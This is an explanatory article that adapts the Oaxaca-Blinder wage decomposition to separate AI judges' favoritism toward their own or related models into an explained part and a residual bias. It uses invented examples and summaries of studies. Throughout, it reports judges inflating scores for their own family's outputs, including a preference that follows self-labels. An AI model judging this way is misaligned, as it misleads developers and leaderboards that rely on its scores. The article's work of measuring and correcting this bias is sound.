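# Decomposing AI judges' favoritism toward related models into explained attributes and residual bias

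## AI judges, favoritism, and why a raw gap does not show bias

An AI judge is a large language model that scores or compares responses written by language models. It receives a question, one or more responses and instructions, and returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". They use it because human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures mostly count the words a response shares with a reference text, which works badly for stories or advice. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2024) describes AI judges as an attempt to combine the scale of an automatic measure with an expert's attention to detail.

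AI judges often give higher scores to responses from their own model or from models by the same developer. Google's auditing guidance lists this among the known faults of AI judges, as *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in October. Higher scores alone do not prove bias, because the responses may be better. Separating the part of the gap due to better responses from the rest is a statistical problem. Economists have worked on a similar one since the 1970s, estimating how much of the pay gap between men and women follows from differences in their qualifications.

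### How a judge works and where its verdicts go

Judging takes two main forms. In a rating, the judge sees one response and gives it a number, commonly on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. A typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write its reasoning and then give a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In a comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a widely copied comparison prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses. Either form can include a reference answer, which helps most when the judge may not know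 the correct one.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, from 45 pairs for ten models to 190 for twenty. Verdicts also depend on the order in which the judge sees the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%, so careful analysts now ask for each verdict twice, once in each order. Ratings avoid both problems, but they can miss a small difference between two good responses and tend to shift when another model replaces the judge.

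A leaderboard averages such verdicts over many questions and ranks models by the result. A company choosing a model, or a developer comparing two versions of one, can run the same kind of test in private. Developers also use judges in training, to filter data and to rank responses for a model to learn from. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to grade answers to SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and used the same judge during training, with a reward of 1 for each answer it marked correct and 0 for any other. If a judge scores a certain kind of response half a point too high, it distorts the ranking on a leaderboard, and in training it leads the new model to produce that kind of response.

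Some researchers use different judges for training and final evaluation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained models with a small judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, and kept the stronger GPT-OSS-120B for the final evaluation. However, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B come from the same family.

### Self-preference and family preference

A candidate is a model whose responses a judge scores. A response is related if it comes from the judge itself or from another model in its family, such as the GPT or Claude models, and unrelated otherwise. A judge shows self-preference when it favors its own responses, and family preference when it favors those of other models in its family. The raw gap is the judge's mean score for related responses minus its mean score for unrelated ones.

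A judge can favor its own output without favoring related models, or the reverse, and some judges do neither. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated both preferences after adjusting for quality. Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the judges never score their own output, so any favor it finds is family preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical question answering, reports a family figure that includes judges scoring their own answers, so the figure cannot show whether judges also favor the other model in their family.

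*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses the word "self" without assuming that a model has any notion of itself, since a model may prefer its own text without recognizing it. The paper defines self-preference in two ways. The narrower definition applies when a judge scores its own outputs higher than others although human annotators find them equally good, which makes self-preference a bias by definition. The wider definition applies whenever a judge favors its own outputs, and it leaves open whether they deserve the higher scores. The wider definition is better suited to measurement because an analyst can observe that a judge favors its own outputs before knowing why.

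### The first measurements

Zheng and colleagues called the effect "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. Their benchmark, MT-bench, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. AI judges compared every pair of models, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged a random share of the questions, casting about 3,000 votes in all. Zheng and colleagues then calculated each model's win rate, the share of comparisons it won, under each AI judge and under the human raters.

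In "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena", GPT-4 as a judge gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The paper draws no conclusion about whether the judges are biased toward themselves, because the data were limited, the differences were small, and the judges also favored some other models.

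The human votes partly control for quality, because they give each candidate a win rate that does not depend on the AI judge, but they do not control for preferences that the judge applies to all candidates. In another test in the same paper, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. A judge that favors padding will raise the win rate of any candidate that writes long answers, possibly including itself, and the comparison with human votes did not hold length or style fixed. A controlled experiment would have to rewrite one model's answer in another's style, and Zheng and colleagues saw no easy way to do that without changing the answer's quality.

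A year later, Panickssery and colleagues asked whether judges favor their own text because they recognize it. They took 1,000 news articles, each with a human-written summary, from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize them. Each model then received pairs containing its own summary and one from another source. In one task it chose the better summary, and in the other it chose the one it had written. Because the order of the summaries could change a model's choice, the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and GPT-4 in 25%.

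GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. After fine-tuning (further training) on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognized their own summaries with over 90% accuracy. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference increased linearly with self-recognition.

This correlation could be a by-product of the fine-tuning, so the researchers also trained copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These copies followed the same linear trend. The researchers then swapped the labels that named each summary's source. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labeled with their own name. On CNN/DailyMail, and with Llama 2 as judge, the swap made no clear difference. The paper describes these results as initial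 evidence that recognition causes preference, which is a fair description.

A raw gap does not show that the preference was undeserved. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the summaries' true quality, so they argue indirectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, while GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with 0.6. If both judges applied the same standard of quality, the numbers would add up to 1. The actual sums were above 1, so on some articles each judge preferred its own summary, and they cannot both be right. But we cannot tell from the sum which judge is at fault, or by how much. Two judges with different tastes, each writing to its own taste, would produce the same excess without recognizing their own summaries.

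### Two judges with the same raw gap

In an invented example, two judges, North and South, rate responses from 1 to 10, and every response is either correct or incorrect.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Share of related responses that are correct | 80% | 60% |
| Share of unrelated responses that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Score for a related response (correct / incorrect) | 9 / 4 | 10 / 5 |
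| Score for an unrelated response (correct / incorrect) | 9 / 4 | 9 / 4 |
| Mean score, related responses | 8 | 8 |
| Mean score, unrelated responses | 7 | 7 |
| Raw gap | 1 | 1 |

North scores every response by the same standard. Its family has a mean of 8 because it answers more questions correctly (80% of its responses score 9 and 20% score 4). South adds a point to every response from its own family, which is no better than its rivals. Someone who sees only the mean scores cannot tell the two judges apart. The usual measure of self-preference subtracts a judge's scores for other models' responses from its scores for its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) objects that this difference is positive when the judge's own responses are better, even without bias.

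A raw gap can also hide bias. If a model family writes worse responses than its rivals, the gap can be zero or negative even when the judge favors that family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Qwen as judge ranked its own answers higher than a panel of outside judges did, even though Qwen's answers ranked first in fewer than one percent of judgments. A count of wins would hardly suggest favoritism.

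### The question economists asked about wages

Demographers were the first to face this problem, when comparing death rates. A town of pensioners has a higher death rate than a university town even if its residents are just as healthy for their age. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference between two groups' rates into two parts. One part comes from composition, such as the share of old people in each town, and the other from different rates among people of the same age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces the method's later development.

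Her question also applies to North and South. If North's family were correct only 60% of the time, like the other models, its mean score would fall from 8 to 7 and North's gap would disappear. South's family is already correct 60% of the time, so South's gap would stay at one point.

Two economists arrived at the same idea without knowing of Kitagawa's work, according to Oaxaca and Sierminska. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, and Alan Blinder, in an article of the same year, asked how much of the difference in average pay between two groups would remain if the groups had the same characteristics. They used regression, which fits an equation that predicts an outcome from measured properties.

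A regression of North's scores on correctness predicts 4 points for an incorrect response and 5 more for a correct one. The 4 is the intercept, the predicted score when every property in the equation is zero. The 5 is a coefficient, the predicted change in the score when one property increases by one unit and the others stay the same. If the analyst added length, it would get its own coefficient, perhaps in points per hundred words. For South, separate regressions on related and unrelated responses give the same coefficient of 5 but different intercepts, 5 for related responses and 4 for unrelated ones. Favoritism can also affect a coefficient. If South gave related responses 9 points when correct and 6.5 when incorrect, their mean would still be 8, but the advantage would come entirely from leniency toward mistakes.

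Correctness is a confounder in North's case because it differs between the groups and also affects the score, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of family membership. A regression of North's scores on family membership alone gives membership a coefficient of 1. When the analyst adds correctness, the coefficient drops to 0 for North but stays at 1 for South.

Regression can include several properties at once, including numeric ones such as length. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the economists' method. The two give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is categorical, and the analyst fits an ordinary linear regression. A judge's votes on answers sorted into correct and incorrect can meet those conditions. If the outcome is a rating from 1 to 10, or a characteristic is a word count, the analyst needs the economists'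 more general method.

The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition can be applied to outcomes other than pay, as Oaxaca (2009) points out in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*. *Decomposing mental health inequities* applies it to ethnic and gender differences in mental health in the United Kingdom. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) apply it to more than nine million American job postings and find that changes in the jobs' observable characteristics account for about two-thirds of a decline in the postings' average exposure to generative AI. No published study appears to have applied the decomposition to the favoritism of AI judges, so the following sections adapt the wage methods to judges. The resulting algebra is not a published finding about any real judge.

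In the adaptation, responses take the place of workers, scores the place of wages, and correctness or length the place of schooling and experience. The method also carries over the economists' main worry, which is how to choose the attributes to account for. In *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, Oaxaca (2007) writes that one might call a wage gap discrimination if it remains after accounting for everything that systematically determines productivity, but he asks whether people can agree on which qualifications are relevant. He suggests that piecework, where pay follows output, is perhaps the only clear case. The nearest equivalent for a judge is a question with a checkable answer. With an essay or a piece of advice, someone has to decide whether thoroughness or tidy formatting counts as a qualification. That choice affects how much of a score gap is left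 unexplained, since style can strongly influence judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judge models and found that style, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, swayed their verdicts far more than the order of the responses did.

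## Choosing which gap to split

The raw gap is the difference between the scores one judge gives to different responses. If several judges have scored the same responses, an analyst can also compare the judges with each other. The mean scores then form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate.

The raw gap is a comparison within one judge's row, so it needs no second judge. It measures how far the judge puts its own family ahead.

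A column comparison uses the responses of one candidate or one family. It subtracts the mean score that outside judges gave those responses from the related judge's mean score for them. The difference measures whether the related judge is more generous to them than outside judges are.

A double difference subtracts the outside judges' row gap from the related judge's row gap. It measures whether the related judge puts its family further ahead than the outside judges do, so all the judges have to score both groups of responses.

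Suppose a third judge, East, scores all the responses in the invented example of North and South. East belongs to neither family and is strict, giving 8 points for a correct response and 3 for an incorrect one.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean score, related / unrelated | 8 / 7 | 8 / 7 |
| East's mean score for the same responses | 7 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| Row gap | 1 | 1 |
| Column gap | 1 | 2 |
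| Double difference | 0 | 1 |

The row gap is the same for both judges. The column gap differs between them but is a point too high for each, because East marks everyone down. East's strictness affects both groups equally, so it cancels out in the double difference, which correctly shows no favoritism by North and one point by South.

The three gaps can also disagree for real judges. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges scored the work of nine models on 178 scientific tasks from 0 to 10. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models. The paper reports the double differences, and the other two gaps can be calculated from its mean scores.

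| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean score for itself / for other models | 7.90 / 5.06 | 7.26 / 6.11 |
| Other judges' mean scores for the same work | 8.10 / 6.09 | 6.80 / 5.76 |
| Row gap | 2.84 | 1.15 |
| Column gap | −0.20 | 0.46 |
| Double difference | 0.83 | 0.11 |

Sol scores other models' work about a point lower than the other judges do, but scores its own work only 0.2 points lower. The resulting double difference of 0.83 is about twice Sol's lead over the second-placed model. Using the column gap alone, Sol would appear slightly hard on itself, and Grok would appear to be the more concerning judge.

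The size of a double difference depends on which unrelated models the analyst includes. Sol scored Claude Opus 5 below the other judges' mean by 1.82 points, but Gemma 4 31B by only 0.37, because Gemma's scores were already under 4 and had less room to fall. Including weak models like Gemma pulls the estimate toward zero. With only the four stronger unrelated models included, the double difference is 1.10 points in favor of Sol's sibling GPT-5.6 Luna and about 1.3 in favor of Sol's own work.

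### What each gap contains

The regression terms from the wage method show why the gaps differ. Suppose judge j's score for a response is an intercept a_j, which reflects the judge's severity, plus β_j points for each unit of an attribute x, plus a bonus δ_j if the response is related. Let X_R and X_U be the mean of x among related and unrelated responses, and let k be an outside judge that favors neither group.

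| Gap | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Row | β_j (X_R − X_U) + δ_j |
| Column | (a_j − a_k) + (β_j − β_k) X_R + δ_j |
| Double difference | (β_j − β_k)(X_R − X_U) + δ_j |

With several attributes, each product becomes a sum over them.

In a column comparison, both judges read identical responses, so differences in response attributes cannot explain the gap. It must come from severity, different valuations of those attributes, or favoritism. A column gap therefore has no explained part in the economists' sense. To learn how much of a judge's preference for its own family comes from correctness or length, an analyst has to decompose the row gap, and can use the double difference to check what is left.

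The double difference can also be positive when a judge gives its family no bonus. Suppose North's family writes 100 more words per response than its rivals, and North adds 0.5 points per 100 words while outside judges add 0.2. The double difference is then 0.3 points, even if North would reward an unrelated model just as much for the same length.

Valuations do differ somewhat in practice. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) examined data in which human annotators and GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, chose between the same pairs of responses. It measured how closely the choices followed a trait, on a scale from −1 to 1. For longer responses, the figure was 0.30 to 0.37 among the human annotators and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. For structured formatting, the figures were 0.22 to 0.26 and 0.29, respectively.

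With a larger grid, an analyst can estimate the double difference in a single regression. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, gives each judge and each candidate its own intercept and adds a term for pairs from the same family. In 7,489 verdicts, judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.

The smallest grid has two judges and two candidates. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna judges gave Luna's answers a mean score of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864. The double difference is −0.009, so there is no sign of favoritism. A grid this small yields the same double difference whichever judge the analyst starts from, so even a large value could not have shown which judge was responsible.

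### Four families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* applies the column comparison to votes. The researchers used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, they formed all six pairs of families, and a judge from each family compared every pair in both orders. That makes 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. A response received 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The researchers averaged the two orders, so a judge that reversed its choice counted as undecided.

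Let P(j, c) be the mean support that judge family j gave candidate family c. The paper splits each cell of the grid into four terms:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall mean, a_j is judge j's generosity, and b_c is candidate c's strength as rated by the whole panel. The last term, γ_jc, is the interaction, which is the extra support judge j gives candidate c. By convention, the b terms sum to zero, and the γ terms sum to zero along every row and column. Each comparison is worth exactly one point, so every judge's average support is 0.5. Therefore μ is 0.5 and a_j is zero for every judge.

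The row statistic for a family f takes the judge's support for its own family, 0.5 + b_f + γ_ff, and subtracts its mean support for the other three. Because the terms sum to zero, the other three b terms average −b_f/3 and the other three γ terms in the row average −γ_ff/3. The subtraction gives

row statistic = 4/3 (b_f + γ_ff)

The column statistic subtracts the support that the other three judges gave family f. All four cells in the column contain the same b_f, so it cancels, and the other judges' γ terms average −γ_ff/3. This leaves

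column statistic = 4/3 γ_ff

The row statistic therefore mixes favoritism with candidate strength, while the column statistic removes strength. A double difference on the same grid equals 16/9 γ_ff. It gives the same information as the column statistic on a larger scale, because votes contain no judge severity to remove.

The table lists the families from strongest to weakest. The row statistics for Llama and Gemma follow from the published support figures, and rounding affects some last digits.

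| Family | Support from its own judge | Mean support from the other judges | Row statistic | Column statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair by the row statistic, but the column statistic gives both the same lift of 0.076. The row statistic overstated Qwen's bias because Qwen is strong, and understated Yi's because Yi is weak. Across the four families, the row statistic has a correlation of 0.95 with ability, which the researchers estimated from the families' wins and losses, while the column statistic has a correlation of −0.24.

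The average lift over all families is 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points of support, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.053 to 0.084. Both statistics give this average because the b terms cancel across all families. A second run with smaller judges at full numerical precision gave 0.066. But the lift depends partly on one judge, Qwen, and falls to 0.037 without it on the panel.

The researchers tested whether differences in quality could account for the lift. They used a logistic regression, which predicts the odds that a judge supports a response. With no other variables included, the same-family term had a coefficient of 0.270, or 31% higher odds. After the researchers added candidate ability, similarity of style, length, and separate intercepts for judges, candidates, opponents and task categories, the coefficient was 0.301.

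Because the ability estimates came from the same judges, the researchers also had people assess quality. Three annotators with graduate training in language processing compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one annotator for failing criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. On the 248 of these that could be matched to complete panel data, the same-family coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382 when the human verdict was added.

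These checks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the design nearly guarantees their result. All four judges score every pair, and exactly one of them shares a family with any given candidate. Same-family status is therefore uncorrelated with a response's length, its human verdict or anything else that is the same for every judge. Adding such a control to a linear regression would not change the same-family coefficient, and adding one to a logistic regression usually moves the coefficient slightly away from zero. The crossed design rules out quality as the explanation. A control can matter if it varies from judge to judge, and the coefficient fell by 61% when the researchers added a control for how predictable the text was to each judge.

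Other judges' votes can also make a fair judge look biased. For example, with four equally good families, three judges might raise their own family's support from 0.5 to 0.6 in every comparison while the fourth judge is fair. The fair judge gives its own family 0.5. Each of the other judges gives that family 0.4 against the judge's favored family and 0.5 against the remaining two, an average of 0.467. The fair judge's column statistic is therefore 0.5 minus 0.467, or 0.033. If Gemma, Yi and Qwen favor themselves enough to produce lifts of about 0.08, this effect alone would give a fair Llama judge a statistic of about 0.02, compared with the 0.034 measured for Llama.

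One remedy is to use a baseline of candidates that no judge on the panel is related to. For each conversation, *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companionship, subtracts the other judges' mean score from a judge's score. It then takes the average of these differences for models from the judge's own vendor and subtracts the average for the neutral candidates. With GPT-5.1 as judge, the result was positive, and it stayed positive without GPT-5.1's own conversations, at 0.169 in English and 0.263 in Chinese, so the judge favored other OpenAI models too.

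### Ratings and the judge's severity

When judges give ratings, some can give fewer points overall than others, and a column gap includes any such difference in severity. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used a column comparison. Five models each filled in the blank in 3,800 German medical flashcards, and nine AI judges, including the same five models, marked every answer correct or incorrect. Physicians also marked the answers, and accepted 66.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's but only 17.8% of Gemma 3 4B's. Because the models differed so much in ability, a row comparison would have revealed little about bias.

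For each answer, the researchers took the judge's mark, 1 or 0, and subtracted the mean mark from judges outside its family. They averaged these differences over all the answers from one model. Four of the five models marked their own answers more favorably than outside judges did, by 7.91 to 16.29 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers 4.42 points less favorably. Judges also marked answers from sibling models, and in five of six comparisons they were more favorable than outside judges, by 4.00 to 11.54 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.17 points lower than outside judges did. All eleven confidence intervals exclude zero.

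Because the answers are identical, neither their quality nor the difficulty of the questions can produce these gaps, but a judge's leniency can. A judge that accepts doubtful answers from every model will also show a positive gap for its own. Philipp and colleagues did not adjust for this. Since every judge marked every answer, an analyst could compute the same paired difference for unrelated models and subtract it.

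Adjusting for a judge's overall leniency can reverse a finding. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, three judges scored 25 models. Llama 4 Maverick scored itself well above what the other judges gave it, but it was lenient toward all the models, by 0.075. With that leniency removed, its favoritism toward its own family was −0.009. Maverick had also ranked itself last of the 25.

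Severity can also hide favoritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 medical questions and judged all the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, out of eight. Every judge has to assign the same eight ranks, so ranks remove severity much as votes do. Differences in severity are often large enough to matter. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark scored by five judges, the gap between the most and least lenient judges was about a third of the range of ability among the models tested.

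### Tastes that all the judges share

All of these comparisons measure a judge against other judges, so none of them can detect a bias that every judge has. Suppose all four judges in *Who Judges Matters* overvalued long answers to the same degree, and Qwen wrote the longest. This would raise every cell in Qwen's column equally, so it would be counted in b_c as candidate strength, and the interaction would stay at zero. The column statistic would not change either if all four judges favored Qwen outright by the same amount.

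More elaborate statistics do not solve this. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) shows that errors shared within a family can be estimated by checking whether judges from the same family agree more than judges from different families. But if an error affects the whole panel, for example through a shared prompt template, no statistic computed within the panel can separate it from the judges' legitimate agreement. The three judges in *K-Bench* ranked the nine models almost identically (agreement of 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the paper warns that a panel can be consistently wrong about the level of its scores.

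Length is a likely example of a shared taste. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, answers ranked 1.31 places better for each doubling in length, after adjusting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. The longer answers may have been more useful to a doctor, but the physicians' blinded review was not yet complete. Adding human judges to the panel may not expose such a taste either. The human annotators studied by Findeis and colleagues also preferred longer and more heavily formatted responses, almost as strongly as GPT-4-Turbo did.

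## Splitting the gap: the formula and a worked example

To decompose a judge's row gap, an analyst needs the judge's scores and a few measured attributes of each response. The analyst fits one regression to the related responses and another to the unrelated ones, then uses the second regression to predict what the related responses would have scored under it. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) gives the formulas for any two groups.

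Research on judges also uses "decomposition" for other calculations, such as the "self-preference decomposition" behind the leniency adjustment in *DistressBench*. The largest remainder for a judge's own family was 0.012, compared with 0.058 elsewhere in the grid, so the paper finds no material self-preference. But the calculation uses no attributes of the responses, so it cannot measure how much of a gap comes from correctness or length.

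### The data table

The table has one row for each response, and all the scores come from the same judge. A few invented rows show the layout:

| Question | Candidate | Related | Judge's score | Quality score | Length (hundred words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The judge itself | 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | Sibling model | 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | Rival A | 0 | 7 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | Rival B | 0 | 6 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
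| 2 | The judge itself | 1 | 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

The third column marks which group a response belongs to. An analyst should leave out the siblings' rows to study self-preference alone, or the judge's own rows to study family preference alone.

Every candidate should answer the same questions, since a family that received easier ones would get a higher mean for that reason alone. The judge should use the same prompt throughout. If it scored a response several times, the analyst can average the scores and keep one row per response. The quality score must come from a source other than the judge under test.

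The analyst can code non-numeric attributes as 0 or 1, for example 1 for a response with bullet points and 0 for one in plain prose. The regressions don't include the question and candidate columns, but the analyst will need them to estimate uncertainty because answers to the same question are not independent.

### From two regressions to two parts

A regression's intercept and coefficients are the ones that minimize the sum of the squared errors, where each error is a response's actual score minus the score the equation predicts. When the equation has an intercept, the errors average exactly zero. If they averaged 0.2, for example, raising the intercept by 0.2 would improve the fit. Putting a group's mean attributes into the equation fitted to that group therefore gives exactly the group's mean score.

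Let Y_R and Y_U be the mean scores of related and unrelated responses, and X_R and X_U the means of an attribute. Each group has its own intercept, a, and its own coefficient, β:

Y_R = a_R + β_R X_R

Y_U = a_U + β_U X_U

With several attributes, each product again becomes a sum over the attributes. The coefficients β_R are the weights the judge gives the attributes in related responses, and β_U are the weights it gives them in unrelated ones.

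The method also needs a mean that nobody has observed, the counterfactual mean:

Y* = a_U + β_U X_R

This is the mean score the related responses would receive if the judge scored them using the equation for unrelated responses. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) introduce the idea in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* with an example of two hospitals with different death rates. They ask how one hospital's death rate would change if its patients had the other hospital's risk factors but the relationship between risk factors and death stayed the same.

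Adding and subtracting Y* leaves the gap unchanged but divides it in two:

Y_R − Y_U = (Y* − Y_U) + (Y_R − Y*)

Replacing each mean with its equation gives the two-part Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition:

Y_R − Y_U = β_U (X_R − X_U) + [(a_R − a_U) + (β_R − β_U) X_R]

The term before the square brackets is the explained part. It weights the difference in attributes between the groups by the unrelated valuation, which serves here as the reference valuation. The part inside the brackets is the residual, the average difference between the scores related responses received and the scores they would have received as unrelated ones. It differs from the errors of the two regressions, which apply to individual responses and average zero within each group.

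### The running example

In the invented example below, a judge scores responses from related models 0.8 points higher than those from unrelated models. Quality and the judge's scores both range from 1 to 10, and length is measured in hundreds of words.

| | Related | Unrelated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 7.6 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean quality | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean length | 4 | 3 | 1 |
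| Intercept | 3.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Coefficient for quality | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Coefficient for length | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Both equations reproduce their group's mean score, as they should:

Related: 3.0 + 0.6 × 7.0 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6

Unrelated: 0.7 + 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.8

The counterfactual mean combines the unrelated equation with the related responses' attributes:

Y* = 0.7 + 0.8 × 7.0 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5

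The explained part is therefore 7.5 − 6.8 = 0.7 points, and the residual is 7.6 − 7.5 = 0.1. The explained part can be split between quality and length. Related responses are half a point better in quality, and the judge gives unrelated responses 0.8 points per point of quality, so quality accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Related responses are also a hundred words longer, and the judge gives unrelated responses 0.3 points per hundred words, so length accounts for 0.3. Together they account for seven-eighths of the gap. Using the judge's rates for related responses instead would give a smaller explained part.

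An attribute contributes to the explained part only if the groups differ in it, as Koh (2026) explains term by term in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*. If both groups averaged 300 words, length would explain none of the gap, even if the judge added a point for every hundred words.

The positive length coefficients are only illustrative. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), AI judges favored shorter responses than human raters did, across all the judges and datasets tested. If the coefficient were negative, a family's longer responses would lower its counterfactual mean and shrink the explained part.

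### Intercepts and slopes in the residual

The residual can be calculated directly from the differences between the two equations, which checks the arithmetic:

| Source | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts | 3.0 − 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Quality coefficients | (0.6 − 0.8) × 7.0 | −1.4 |
| Length coefficients | (0.1 − 0.3) × 4 | −0.8 |
| Residual | 2.3 − 1.4 − 0.8 | 0.1 |

The intercept is the predicted score for a response with zero quality and zero words, which cannot exist, so the 2.3 does not show that the judge gives its family a bonus for no reason. Jann shows that changing an attribute's zero point shifts part of the gap between the intercept and the slopes. Suppose the analyst subtracts 5 from every quality score, so that a middling response has a quality of zero. The intercept difference falls to 1.3, the quality term becomes −0.4, and the length term stays at −0.8. The judge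 and the responses have not changed, and the residual is still 0.1.

The same problem affects categorical attributes. If responses come as prose, bullet points or tables, the analyst must choose one format as the baseline, and that choice changes how the residual divides between the intercept and format. It does not change the residual or format's total contribution to the explained part. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words doesn't change any part of the decomposition, because the lengths become 100 times larger and the coefficient 100 times smaller.

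An analyst should therefore report the whole residual, and break it down only for attributes with a meaningful zero, such as length in words. A quality scale from 1 to 10 has no meaningful zero, so a claim that the judge "penalizes its family 1.4 points on quality" would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### The three-part version and its interaction

Kitagawa's 1955 article already included a version with three components, as Oaxaca and Sierminska note. It separates out the part of the gap that exists only because the groups differ in their attributes and in their equations at the same time. The regression form is

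Y_R − Y_U = β_U (X_R − X_U) + [(a_R − a_U) + (β_R − β_U) X_U] + (β_R − β_U)(X_R − X_U)

The explained part stays the same. The bracketed term, which Jann calls the coefficients effect, now uses the mean attributes of unrelated responses. It measures how many points the average unrelated response would gain if the judge scored it the way it scores related ones. The last term is the interaction.

| Part | Calculation | Points |
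|---|---|---|
| Explained part | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.7 |
| Coefficients effect | 2.3 − 0.2 × 6.5 − 0.2 × 3 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 | −0.3 |
| Gap | 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.8 |

The coefficients effect and the interaction add up to the residual of 0.1. Unlike the intercept term, neither depends on where an attribute's scale has its zero.

Wang and colleagues also applied a three-part version to the decline in job postings' exposure to generative AI. From the third quarter of 2023, a shift in hiring away from exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39.5%. The remaining 8.5% came from the interaction between the two, because employers tended to move their hiring toward jobs whose exposure was falling.

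For a judge, the interaction shows whether favor toward related responses grows or shrinks as responses gain the attributes in which the family is ahead. In the example, the judge starts related responses higher but gives them less for each extra point of quality and each extra hundred words. The equations predict these scores for the same response under each label:

| Response | Scored as related | Scored as unrelated | Favor |
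|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 5, 200 words | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
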